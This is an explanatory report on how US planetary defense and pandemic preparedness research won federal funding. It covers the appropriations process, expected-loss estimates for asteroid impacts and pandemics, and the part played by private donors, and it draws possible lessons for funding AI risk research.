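# How planetary defense and pandemic preparedness research won public funding, and what this suggests for AI risk research

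## The two hazards and how public research money is granted

Planetary defense is the effort to find asteroids and comets that could strike the Earth and to work out how to deflect them. Pandemic preparedness is the effort to get ready for outbreaks of infectious disease. In the United States, both started with a few scientists, advocates and private donors, and the federal government now pays for most of both. NASA's asteroid programme grew from about $4 million a year to about $300 million. Pandemic money arrived in far larger sums after each outbreak, but much of it did not last. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as systems that escape their developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon, now want public money too. Whether they can learn anything from the two older fields depends partly on the details of American budgeting.

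### Near-Earth objects by size

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Astronomy's *An asteroid impact could wipe out a city* defines this as an orbit that comes within 120 million miles (193 million km) of the Sun. Earth orbits at about 93 million miles. Astronomers treat an object as a threat if it is at least 140 m across and will pass within 4.6 million miles of Earth.

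Diameter matters more than anything else about an asteroid. At a given speed and density, doubling it multiplies the energy of the impact by eight. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) sets out the consequences by size:

| Diameter | Average gap between impacts | Estimated number of objects | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Likely damage |
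|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 80–180 years | 2.6–5.5 million | 2 | Fireball, airburst, shock wave; minor damage |
| 50 m | 1,500 years | over 310,000 | 10 | Local, like the largest existing thermonuclear weapon |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | about 24,000 | about 500 | Regional or national |
| 300–500 m | 64,000–130,000 years or more | 3,500–7,200 | up to 10,000 | Continental |
| 1 km | 520,000 years | about 900 | 80,000 | Global, with many millions dead |

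An object about 20 m across burst in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, breaking windows over a wide area and injuring more than a thousand people, mostly with flying glass. Nobody had spotted it beforehand. A 140 m object could destroy a city and devastate the region around it. The place of impact matters less for a 1 km object, because the dust would dim sunlight and ruin harvests far away.

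Survey completeness is the share of objects above a given size that astronomers have found and tracked. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) counts 873 known asteroids above 1 km, with about 50 left to find, and 11,343 above 140 m, with about 14,000 left. The survey is therefore roughly 95% complete for the largest class and 45% for the middle one. For the smallest class, completeness is very low and poorly known. Physics Today's *How many asteroids are out there exactly*, written when the catalogue was much shorter, estimated that there were 1 million objects above 20 m and that fewer than 1% had been found. The National Academies later gave a range several times higher. NASA's whole catalogue, across all sizes, holds 39,123 asteroids, so the known share of the small ones is still under 2%.

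The search can be completed, which matters a great deal for its funding. Once astronomers know an orbit well, they can predict it for decades, and survey teams can report how much is left to do.

### What pandemic preparedness covers

Preparing for pandemics never ends in that way. New pathogens keep emerging, stored vaccines expire and health workers must be paid every year. The work is also spread over several agencies, as outlined in *Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a briefing from the Washington policy group Center Forward.

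Surveillance means noticing an outbreak early. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks cases as they occur and shares the data with health workers and officials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is responsible for most of the research. It has developed a "prototype pathogen" approach, in which scientists work on vaccines and treatments for a whole family of viruses so that they have a head start when an unknown member of the family appears.

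Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and tests that the government develops or holds against outbreaks and biological attacks. Few private customers want a smallpox vaccine, so the government pays for much of the work. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays firms to develop these products, the Project BioShield programme supports their purchase, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. Center Forward credits BARDA with moving 13 products into the stockpile in recent years.

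Grants are the least visible part. The CDC funds state and local health departments, and the Department of Health and Human Services funds hospitals, for staff, plans, laboratories and exercises. In a year without an emergency, these grants buy few things that a politician can point to.

The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, shows that the parts of preparedness depend on one another, because spending on a vaccine did not make up for weak detection. According to Center Forward, BARDA's earlier spending let manufacturers increase vaccine production quickly, and doses from the stockpile went where they were needed most. But testing grew too slowly to contain the outbreak early, and the vaccine ran short.

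The two fields also differ in scale. The group of federal agencies that plans countermeasures estimated that it would need $79.5 billion for 2023 to 2027, and that it would fall $46.4 billion short if Congress held spending at the 2023 level. These agencies would spend the money themselves, so the shortfall deserves some caution. The remaining $33.1 billion is a more solid figure, and it implies about $6.6 billion a year on countermeasures alone, some twenty times what NASA spends on planetary defense.

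### One dollar's route to a telescope

NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to find asteroids. Its funding for fiscal 2026 (October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026) is a useful example because the amount changed during the budget process.

An agency first drafts a proposal for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB returns it with changes, and the President sends Congress the combined result, known as the President's budget request. The law requires the request by the first Monday in February, but Presidents sometimes miss that deadline. The request for fiscal 2026 came in May 2025, and the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* dates NASA's 2027 request to April 3, 2026.

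The 2026 request proposed cutting NASA's budget from about $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion (NASA, 2025, summary tables), but it did not propose cutting NEO Surveyor. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, up from $255.7 million in fiscal 2024, within a budget line (a separately named amount for one programme) called Planetary Defense.

A request is only a proposal, and NASA can't spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation, which lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one year. A separate act, called an authorization, creates or continues a programme and may suggest a sum, but provides no money. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that this separation comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. Congress can therefore fund a programme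 whose authorization has expired. It can also give an authorized programme less than the suggested sum, or nothing, even if the authorization specifies "not less than" some amount. An underfunded agency still has its legal duty, and it generally may not take money from other accounts to carry it out.

NASA's duty to look for asteroids of 140 m dates from a 2005 law, the Brown Act. The telescope received funding even though Congress had passed no new NASA authorization since 2022, as Kiraly and Koeppel (2026) point out in *NASA is funded. Now what?*

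That money came through the Appropriations Committees. According to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), each chamber's committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one yearly bill. The subcommittee for Commerce, Justice and Science handles both NASA and the Commerce Department. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. The full committee gives each subcommittee a spending ceiling. A subcommittee at its ceiling can add to one programme only by taking from another in the same bill, so asteroid detection and government AI testing then compete for money.

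Other members of Congress can ask a subcommittee to fund a named programme at a particular level, or to add a sentence directing an agency to do something. Outside groups also write in with requests. For a small field with a few supporters in Congress, these requests are the practical way to change a funding level.

In the summer of 2025, the House committee's bill matched the $266.3 million request for NEO Surveyor, according to a comparison by the scientific society AGU (2025). The final law provided $300 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. The President signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered.

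Such a law is terse and typically gives one lump sum to a large account. A draft for fiscal 2027 from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) grants its sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". Congress divides the money further through report language, which appears in the committees' written reports and in a joint explanatory statement that both chambers agree on. Aherne (2023) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that this language does not bind an agency as a statute does, though Congress expects agencies to comply. An agency that ignores it must go back to the same subcommittee for money the next year. Congress can also write the explanatory statement into the law by reference, and Kiraly reports that it did so for 2026.

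NASA then had 45 days to present a spending plan. The previous year's law had set the same deadline and required a figure for each "program, project, or activity"; House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to NASA about that plan in July 2025, well after it was due. CDC's *Operating Plans* (2024) describes a similar routine, in which officials build a plan from the enacted bill and the report that comes with it. The figures can still change after that. NASA's published totals for fiscal 2024 include adjustments from an operating plan of September 2024, the last month of that fiscal year. After the plan is made, NASA signs contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work proceeds.

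A President who dislikes the outcome may still try not to spend the money, which is called impoundment. According to Saturno and Lynch, agencies may not spend less than Congress appropriates, with limited exceptions, but OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called appropriations a "ceiling, not a floor". One tactic is the pocket rescission, in which the White House proposes to cancel money too close to the end of the fiscal year for Congress to respond. In the 2026 law, Congress tried to block this for NASA by requiring the agency to spend "no less than" a stated amount on each science division.

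### Regular, emergency and advance money

The yearly spending bills cover only about a third of federal spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. Most of the rest is mandatory spending such as Social Security. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that this money goes to everyone who qualifies, without a yearly vote on the total. Almost all funding for asteroid surveys and vaccine research comes from the third that Congress must renew each year.

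Congress rarely passes its regular appropriations bills on time. Saturno and Lynch count four years since fiscal 1977 in which every regular bill became law before the fiscal year began, most recently for fiscal 1997. The usual stopgap is a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. Most such resolutions forbid agencies to start new programmes, which greatly favours anyone who already has a budget line over those who do not, including AI researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* finds exceptions, called "anomalies", even in resolutions that last a whole year, but someone has to get them written into the text.

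Appropriations for fiscal 2027 are late, as usual. On September 1, 2026, the House cleared a stopgap to run until December 11 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Senate appropriators did not publish their figure for NASA, $24.9 billion, until November 12 (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) called it very likely that the final decision would fall to the new Congress in January. By early December, OMB was already preparing for another stopgap to March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

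An emergency supplemental is a one-time appropriation that Congress passes outside this cycle in response to a crisis. It can pass quickly, often without the usual committee drafting session, and agencies can generally use the money at once, with no deadline for spending it. But a continuing resolution the following year copies only the regular bills, so a health department that hired people with emergency money has no regular funding to pay them.

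An advance appropriation addresses a different problem, uncertainty about next year's funding. Congress grants the money now for use one or more fiscal years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* traces the practice to airport grants in 1962 and lists veterans' hospitals as a current user. It protects a programme against shutdowns and late bills, but Congress can still take the money back. Lawmakers took back $650 million of the $4 billion they had advanced for rental assistance in fiscal 2012 before the programme could use it. Congress also limits how much it will commit in this way.

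### A test of sustained funding

Funding is sustained if it is part of an agency's regular yearly budget and continues both through years without a disaster and under a government that wants to end it.

It is easy to check whether money is in the regular budget, but harder to judge whether funding holds up in quiet years, because a sum can stay level while its buying power falls. Kiraly calculates that after several flat budgets, NASA's science directorate can buy little more than it could in fiscal 2016. Nearly every year is quiet for asteroids, so there are many years to examine. For pandemics, the most informative years are those between outbreaks, after the emergency money has run out.

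Surviving a hostile government is the hardest of the three to judge, because it can only be tested when somebody tries to end the programme. NEO Surveyor's $300 million is poor evidence because the White House had asked to raise the telescope's budget while cutting the rest of the agency. Missions that the White House had marked for cancellation and Congress then funded are better evidence of protection, though one rescue in one year is a short record.

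A fall in spending does not always mean failure. In its 2026 request, NASA projected $346.3 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2027 and $81 million in fiscal 2028. Nearly all of the drop came from the NEO Surveyor telescope, whose construction would be largely over. The program should then be judged by whether the search for near-Earth objects continues. One-time money can also buy something that lasts, such as a finished telescope or a licensed vaccine.

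### Asteroids, 1980–2026

- **1980:** Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and colleagues propose that an impact caused the extinction of the dinosaurs.
- **1992:** A NASA workshop publishes a plan for an international search, the Spaceguard Survey.
- **July 1994:** Fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter.
- **1998:** NASA adopts the Spaceguard goal: to find 90% of NEOs of 1 km or more within ten years.
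- **August 2003:** A NASA team reports on extending the search to smaller objects, a study listed in NASA's *Supporting Documents*.
- **December 2005:** The Brown Act sets a target of 90% of objects of 140 m or more by 2020.
- **February 2013:** An asteroid of about 20 m explodes near Chelyabinsk.
- **January 2016:** NASA opens its Planetary Defense Coordination Office.
- **September 2022:** NASA's DART spacecraft hits a small asteroid and changes its orbit.
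- **April 2023:** NASA publishes a planetary defense strategy.
- **January 2026:** The fiscal 2026 law provides $300 million for NEO Surveyor.

### Pandemics, 1980–2026

- **June 1981:** The CDC publishes the first report of the disease later named AIDS.
- **1999:** The CDC sets up a national stockpile of medicines.
- **Autumn 2001:** Letters containing anthrax kill five people in the United States.
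- **2003:** SARS spreads from China to more than two dozen countries.
- **July 2004:** The Project BioShield Act becomes law.
- **December 2006:** The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) becomes law and creates BARDA.
- **2009:** A new H1N1 influenza virus causes a pandemic.
- **December 2014:** Congress passes emergency money for Ebola.
- **September 2016:** Congress passes emergency money for Zika.
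- **March 2020:** Congress passes the first emergency supplemental for COVID-19.
- **2022:** Mpox spreads across several continents.
- **September 2023:** Many of PAHPA's authorizations expire.
- **November 2026:** Senate appropriators release their fiscal 2027 health bill, by the account in Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

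## How the risks were estimated and the work was costed

A budget office has to compare programmes that do very different things, which is easier when costs and benefits are given per year. Asteroid impacts and pandemics are hard to compare this way because most years have neither disaster. In 1992, NASA's *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* listed no fully documented human deaths from falling space rocks. Scientists in both fields therefore estimated yearly harm by multiplying the harm a disaster would do by its chance of happening in any one year.

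### A yearly death toll for asteroids

In 1980, Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and colleagues argued that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. An object roughly 10 km across had apparently ruined ecosystems all over the planet, which gave astronomers a reason to think about damage far from the crater. NASA convened a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981 to consider what this meant for people. The proceedings were never published, but according to *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), the workshop's estimates of how often objects strike and its discussion of a threshold for global disaster influenced most of the later work.

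Ten years later the House of Representatives asked NASA how to speed up the search. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), edited by the NASA astronomer David Morrison, proposed a network of telescopes that would raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand. With this network, a nearly complete census of large objects would take about 25 years instead of several centuries. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro supported better study of the hazard partly because it cost so little compared with other things that civilization pays for.

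To say what the census was worth, Morrison and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman needed the expected number of deaths per year:

E = Σ f(D) × N(D)

Here f(D) is the number of impacts per year by objects of size D, N(D) is the number of people such an impact would kill, and Σ means adding up the products for all sizes. Chapman and Morrison published their analysis in *Nature* in January 1994 and set out the arithmetic in a chapter with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk.

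The estimates of impact frequency came mainly from the Moon, whose dark plains have recorded impacts for about 3 billion years. To estimate deaths from small impacts, Morrison and colleagues started with the area of forest flattened by the 1908 explosion at Tunguska, Siberia. They scaled this area to the energy of the impact and multiplied it by the world's average population density. For large impacts, they relied on climate models. Enough dust in the stratosphere would cool the surface by a few degrees for months and destroy harvests, and few countries store a year's food. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and used 1.5 billion deaths in their calculation.

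| Impact | How often | Deaths per impact | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Tunguska | Every few centuries | About 14,000 | Tens |
| Just above the threshold for global catastrophe | Twice per million years | 1.5 billion | About 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | Once per 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

The middle row is 1.5 billion × 2 ÷ 1,000,000. Tsunamis from ocean impacts add perhaps hundreds of deaths a year, though the authors call that figure very uncertain. A person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact is about 1 in 20,000. Journalists liked to compare this with other risks. Ball, in *Beware bolts from the blue*, told newspaper readers that an impact was as likely to kill them as an aeroplane crash.

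Nearly all of the total comes from objects a little above the threshold. Smaller objects kill too few people to add much, and much larger ones add little because they are so rare and can't kill more people than are alive. This is why the 1992 plan targeted objects of 1 km or more.

The threshold is also the weakest part of the calculation. Morrison and colleagues thought their estimate of its energy could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, so the average gap between catastrophes could be anywhere from 100,000 years to several million. If each catastrophe kills 1.5 billion people, that is an average of 15,000 deaths a year for a gap of 100,000 years and about 500 for a gap of 3 million. The 1.5 billion comes from their definition of a catastrophe, because nobody had modelled how many people would starve.

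### Why a survey lowers the estimated risk

Finding an asteroid doesn't change its orbit. In nearly every case, though, it shows that the object will miss the Earth for at least the next century. The odds of an impact mostly express ignorance about which objects are on a collision course, so objects that astronomers have found and cleared drop out of the sum. If C is survey completeness for a given size, the remaining risk is:

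E = Σ (1 − C) × f(D) × N(D)

In 2002, NASA used this reasoning when it asked a team whether to search for smaller objects. Grant Stokes of MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the twelve-member team, which included asteroid scientists, engineers and Air Force officers. He and another member ran asteroid surveys, so the team had a stake in the answer.

Objects about 2 km across show how the calculation works. In NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), the team estimated that one strikes every 5.6 million years or so and would kill 20% of a world population of 6 billion. That gives about 214 expected deaths a year. The team also projected that existing surveys would have found 84% of these objects by 2008, leaving 34 deaths a year. It repeated the sum for every size and for three kinds of damage:

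| Kind of damage | People affected per year, all objects | Same, undiscovered objects only (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Blast on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunami | 182 | 156 |
| Global climate effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | 1,254 | 295 |

Surveys alone, with no deflection, had reduced the total estimated risk by about three-quarters. Most of the reduction was in the risk of global effects, because the large objects that cause them are bright and easy to find. The surveys had barely reduced the tsunami risk, which comes mostly from objects well under 1 km across.

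The tsunami row counts people living where the water would reach. The team expected many of them to escape, so it treated the number as a stand-in for property damage. Actual deaths might be only a tenth as high. With that correction, the remaining toll is closer to 155 a year than 295, although the study's summary gives a figure of about 300 "casualties".

Astronomers can estimate how complete an asteroid catalogue is without knowing exactly how many asteroids exist. One method is to count how often a telescope picks up objects that are already in the catalogue. If 90 of the 100 objects it sees in some size range are already catalogued, the catalogue is about 90% complete for that range. Selection effects tend to make such estimates of the population too low, which makes a survey look more complete than it is. Still, officials get a percentage that they can compare with a target. By 2009,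 according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), NASA was close to finding 90% of the objects larger than 1 km across.

Long-period comets can arrive from the outer solar system with a year's warning or less, and no catalogue will list them beforehand. In 1993, Morrison and colleagues attributed roughly a quarter of the total impact risk to such comets. NASA's team lowered this estimate to about 1%, partly by counting close approaches. Between 1900 and 2002, 155 near-Earth asteroids came within 0.1 astronomical units (15 million km) of Earth, but only two long-period comets did. If the lower share is right, a survey of asteroids can remove almost all of the measured risk. The very largest impacts may be an exception, since the team thought it possible, even likely, that comets cause most of those.

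### How NASA's team arrived at 140 metres

The team wanted the next survey to eliminate 90% of the risk from objects smaller than 1 km. It called this goal realistic but did not derive the figure from anything else. To find the size limit the survey would need, it calculated how much of that risk would disappear if astronomers found 90% of all the hazardous objects above a given size. Existing surveys would eliminate 17% of the risk by 2008. Lowering the size limit to 140 m would eliminate 90%.

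Lowering the target below 140 m would reduce the risk only a little further. Most rocky objects under about 150 m break up in the air, and the tsunami risk is greatest for objects of roughly 200 to 300 m. In the team's central estimate, objects larger than 110 m account for 93% of the risk from objects under 1 km. When the team repeated the calculation with its lowest and highest estimates of damage, the way the risk was divided among sizes changed little. The 140 m target depends on this division, which the team knew better than the total risk.

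To estimate the cost, the team simulated 28 possible search systems based on the ground, in space or both, accounting for weather, moonlight and the background glow of the sky. Several could reach the goal within 20 years for $236 million to $397 million in 2003 dollars. Meeting a ten-year deadline would require a telescope in a Venus-like orbit.

The benefits were harder to price. The team used the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Research for the US Environmental Protection Agency implied a value of about $7 million for an American. The team scaled this by income to get a world average of $1.6 million, then added $98,000 per person for lost infrastructure.

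A rough calculation reproduces the result. The team expected a finished survey to reduce the yearly death toll from about 300 to under 30. At $1.7 million per person, sparing those 270 people is worth about $460 million a year, more than the full cost of any system on the team's list. An American budget official might count only the benefit to the United States, which had nearly 5% of the world's population. Using the team's dollar values for the United States, that benefit is roughly $95 million a year, which would repay the survey's cost in about two and a half to four years.

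These average returns for whole systems are much higher than the return on the extra spending needed to meet the 140 m target. A single 1 m telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii would have cost $34.7 million, including ten years of operation, and NASA's team estimated its benefits at $4.1 billion, or 119 times its cost. A 2 m telescope in low Earth orbit would have cost $268.5 million and brought benefits of $4.6 billion. The extra $234 million would therefore have bought less than $500 million of extra benefit in the first decade, which is still worthwhile but a return of only about two to one. The cheaper telescope would not have reached the 90% goal within 20 years, so that goal, more than the comparison of costs and benefits, led to the larger systems.

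Over a century, the expensive telescope looks much better, with about $12.5 billion in additional benefits. But the example spreadsheet the team printed adjusts future benefits only for inflation, so a life saved in 2090 counts as much as one saved in 2010. A budget office would normally apply a discount rate, which would lower the estimate.

The cost estimates also turned out to be too low. NASA's $300 million for NEO Surveyor in fiscal 2026 is more than the team's lowest estimate for an entire survey, although inflation explains part of the difference. But the case for a survey holds even if the estimates were far too low. At four times the team's highest estimate, a finished survey would pay for itself in about three and a half years, based on the worldwide figures.

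### What a pandemic costs in an average year

Early estimates of pandemic risk measured lost income rather than deaths. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US National Academy of Medicine organised an international panel, the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future. Its report, *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), estimated that pandemics could cost the world more than $6 trillion over the 21st century, or about $60 billion in an average year. It proposed spending an additional $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, most of it to strengthen national health systems.

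The $4.5 billion in spending pays for itself if it prevents at least 7.5% of the $60 billion in losses. The return is 13 to 1 only if the money prevents every pandemic.

In *Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) used a method closer to the one for asteroids. They drew a curve of the yearly chance that an influenza pandemic would exceed any given severity. Averaging over the curve gave about 720,000 expected deaths a year. They put a money value on these deaths, added the lost income and arrived at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Most of this loss came from rare, severe pandemics. If losses are $500 billion, the Commission's $4.5 billion would pay for itself by preventing less than 1% of them. The difference between the $60 billion and $500 billion estimates comes more from including the value of lives lost than from new findings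 about influenza.

The gap in spending between pandemic preparedness and planetary defense is much smaller than the gap in expected deaths. Fan, Jamison and Summers's estimate of annual pandemic deaths is about 2,400 times the 300 a year that NASA's team attributed to undiscovered asteroids, while planned American spending on medical countermeasures is about twenty times NASA's spending on planetary defense. The comparison is rough, because it sets worldwide deaths against American spending and ignores how much risk each dollar removes. An asteroid survey removes nearly all of the risk it addresses, but nobody knows what fraction of a pandemic's harm preparedness would prevent.

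After COVID-19, estimates of pandemic damage could rely partly on experience instead of modelling. In *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2024) put the economic damage from COVID-19 in the trillions of dollars and investment in preparedness at around $10 billion a year. They estimated COVID-19 health support between 2020 and 2023, which went mainly to the response, at $91.6 billion, equal to about nine years of preparedness investment at that rate.

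A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, but the average yearly loss also depends on how often such pandemics occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 costs $10 trillion, and that spending $10 billion a year on preparedness would prevent 10% of that loss.

| Assumed frequency | Expected loss per year | Benefit per dollar spent | Share of loss to prevent to break even |
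|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 15 years | $667 billion | $6.70 | 1.5% |
| Once in 50 years | $200 billion | $2.00 | 5% |
| Once in 100 years | $100 billion | $1.00 | 10% |
| Once in 450 years | $22 billion | $0.22 | 45% |

The range of frequencies reflects how uncertain the true rate is. The world has had two respiratory pandemics on this scale in roughly 110 years, in 1918 and 2020. If they strike at random and at a constant rate, two events in that time are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about once in 15 years to once in 450 (a 95% confidence interval). Whether the programme looks worth its cost depends on where in this range the true rate lies. Adding a value for lives would improve the result in every row, and a less effective programme would worsen it.

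### Benefits that last and benefits that stop

NASA's team separated two benefits of an asteroid search. Cataloguing an object permanently removes its share of the risk, so this benefit continues after the telescope shuts down. The search can also detect an unknown object days or months before it hits, in time to evacuate people, but it provides such warnings only while it is running. This distinction also explains why preparedness is harder to fund.

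Nearly all the costs of preparedness are recurring. A laboratory that can detect new viruses loses that ability if its staff leave. Fan and colleagues describe a cycle of prevention, preparedness, response and recovery that begins again after every pandemic, so the costs continue indefinitely.

Success is also hard to see. An astronomer can report progress even in a year when nothing came near the Earth, but a health department that contains an outbreak early can't show that it prevented a pandemic, because most outbreaks would have died out anyway. It can count laboratories, trained staff and stored doses, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much these reduce the risk. Fan and colleagues add that people and governments prefer immediate rewards to later ones. This preference does more harm to a programme that has no yearly results to report.

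### Can tiny probabilities and huge losses mislead?

Many people distrust these estimates. Asteroids have never killed 3,000 people in a year, and perhaps never will. The average comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large death toll, and a modest error in either can change the answer tenfold. Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens immense harm unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a harm large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If expected-loss calculations justify handing over the wallet, they seem a poor guide to public spending.

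This objection is weak for asteroids because the frequency of impacts is estimated from evidence. Morrison and colleagues considered the average impact rate known to within a factor of two across a huge range of energies, because estimates from lunar craters and telescope counts broadly agree. The threat in Pascal's mugging has no such record to support it. The record for pandemics is much thinner than for asteroids, and the method is even less well supported for hazards that have never occurred, which include most catastrophic risks from AI.

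The largest impacts also don't dominate the expected death toll. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs add an average of only 50 deaths a year, fewer than far smaller impacts do. This holds as long as one counts only people now alive. Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could make the rarest impacts dominate the total, and the problem of Pascal's mugging would then return. Neither NASA's team nor Morrison and his colleagues based their case for a survey on those future lives.

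A budget office can also check whether the decision changes across the plausible range of estimates, rather than rely on one average. NASA's team had low and high estimates for each kind of damage, which together put the remaining toll at between about 80 and about 1,100 people a year. In nearly every case the benefits of the new search exceeded its costs in the first year, and in a few of the lowest cases it took a year or two longer. That consistency is a much better argument for the search than the figure of 300 alone. The pandemic calculation above fails the same check because the answer changes from yes to no within the plausible range of frequencies. Its defenders have to argue from the value of lives or from better evidence that preparedness works.

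It is less clear whether such figures persuade the public. Morrison and colleagues describe a survey of 200 students at the University of Oregon, who first read seven pages of press articles about impacts. The students ranked asteroids 14th of 24 hazards in risk to the American public, above floods and air travel, and gave modest support to detection. When told that scientists expect a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 56% felt that they needn't worry in their own lifetimes, which is reasonable. But 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years, which doesn't follow from the average. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but Morrison and colleagues had seen other scientists make the same mistake.

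## What private money paid for

Private donors in both fields began paying for work before most of these estimates existed. They funded research, telescopes, exercises for officials, and early work on a space telescope that was never built. Some of what they started now has federal funding, while the rest still depends on donors.

It is hard to tell how much of the later public money these gifts brought in. Donors and the groups they fund wrote most of the histories and tend to claim credit for what governments did next. The order of events is weak evidence, because a disaster often came between the gift and the appropriation. Stronger evidence would be a government agency taking over the specific work a donor had paid for.

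| Function | What donors bought | Private money | Did public money follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Spacewatch, an early asteroid search | Part of a $5 million telescope, plus earlier gifts | Yes, NASA now pays for its main work |
| Equipment | Mirrors for the Rubin Observatory, 2008 | $30 million | Yes, over $800 million, but federal agencies were already involved |
| Equipment | Small grants to asteroid observers, since 1997 | About $673,000 | No |
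| Equipment | Sentinel, a planned space telescope, 2012–2016 | $450 million sought, very little raised | No, NASA developed a different telescope |
| Demonstrations | Early work on deflecting and detecting asteroids | Modest, exact sum unclear | No clear link |
| People and ideas | The Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme, 2000–2010 | $44.1 million | Yes, but after the anthrax letters |
| Exercises for officials | Dark Winter, June 2001 | Small | Yes, but after the anthrax letters |
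| Shared funds | CEPI, a vaccine coalition, since 2017 | $200 million of the first $460 million | Yes, governments joined from the start |

Some donors also paid for lobbying, including a 2021 campaign for $30 billion in federal pandemic money.

### Telescopes and their parts

Spacewatch, a University of Arizona project, has observed asteroids from Kitt Peak since 1984. It used an electronic detector when most asteroid hunters still worked with photographic film. According to Spacewatch's *Funding*, Bernard Oliver, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, saved the project in the early 1980s with a personal gift. Later donors included the Packard, Kirsch and Paul G. Allen foundations. The Air Force, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also gave grants.

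Its second telescope, with a 1.8 m mirror, cost $5 million. The University of Arizona's *New asteroid-searching telescope makes its first find* (2000) lists foundations, companies and individuals among the telescope's funders, along with NASA and the Air Force. In a report on one NASA grant, Gehrels (1997) noted that it did not cover the detector, computers or running costs. The project still needed money for these from NASA and others.

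A gift also paid for more work than a grant of the same size. The university charged 53.5% overhead on federal grants but withheld only 6% of gifts above $1,000. A $100,000 gift therefore left $94,000 for the work, while a $100,000 grant left about $65,000 if the university calculated overhead as a percentage of direct costs, as American universities normally do. Gifts also came with fewer restrictions, so the staff could use them to buy equipment at short notice and keep observing.

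NASA has since taken over most of the cost. McMillan, Brucker and colleagues (2026), in *SPACEWATCH Astrometry of Near-Earth Asteroids for Planetary Defense*, report that NASA's planetary defense office fully funds Spacewatch's work on asteroid orbits. The Brinson Foundation still supports a side project to measure how the brightness of about five asteroids a year changes as they spin. By the team's count, Spacewatch observed 57.5% of the potentially hazardous asteroids that anyone observed between September 2015 and May 2025.

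Spacewatch is the clearest case in either field of public money replacing gifts for the same work. But the change took decades, and by then NASA was paying for a whole network of searches. Oliver's gift kept Spacewatch going until NASA had a programme that could support it, but there is no sign that the gift persuaded NASA to start that programme.

The Planetary Society, a membership organisation that promotes space exploration, has paid for much smaller projects. In 1982 it began supporting Eleanor Helin's asteroid search at Palomar Observatory in California (Planetary Society, *Gene Shoemaker Near-Earth Object Grants*). Since 1997 it has also given grants to observers, many of them skilled amateurs. Betts (2025), in *Supporting asteroid defense*, counts 88 awards worth about $673,000 over 28 years, or roughly $7,600 each on average.

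Small grants can make a large difference to an observatory. An observatory in France had lost more than 75% of its effective observing time to a faulty camera, and a 2025 grant of $3,799 paid for a replacement. Another $12,800 went towards a new camera for a survey telescope in Morocco, widening its field of view by 70%. The telescope's old camera was to go to a telescope in Switzerland, where it would widen the field of view by 350%.

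The Society moved these grants to work that public money had left undone; the grants didn't attract that money. In 1997 the Society wanted observers to find objects at least 1 km across. By 2008, professional surveys had nearly finished finding these, so the Society shifted its grants to follow-up observations. A survey telescope has to move on to the next patch of sky, but ruling out an impact can take dozens of observations, and astronomers can lose a new object if nobody tracks it.

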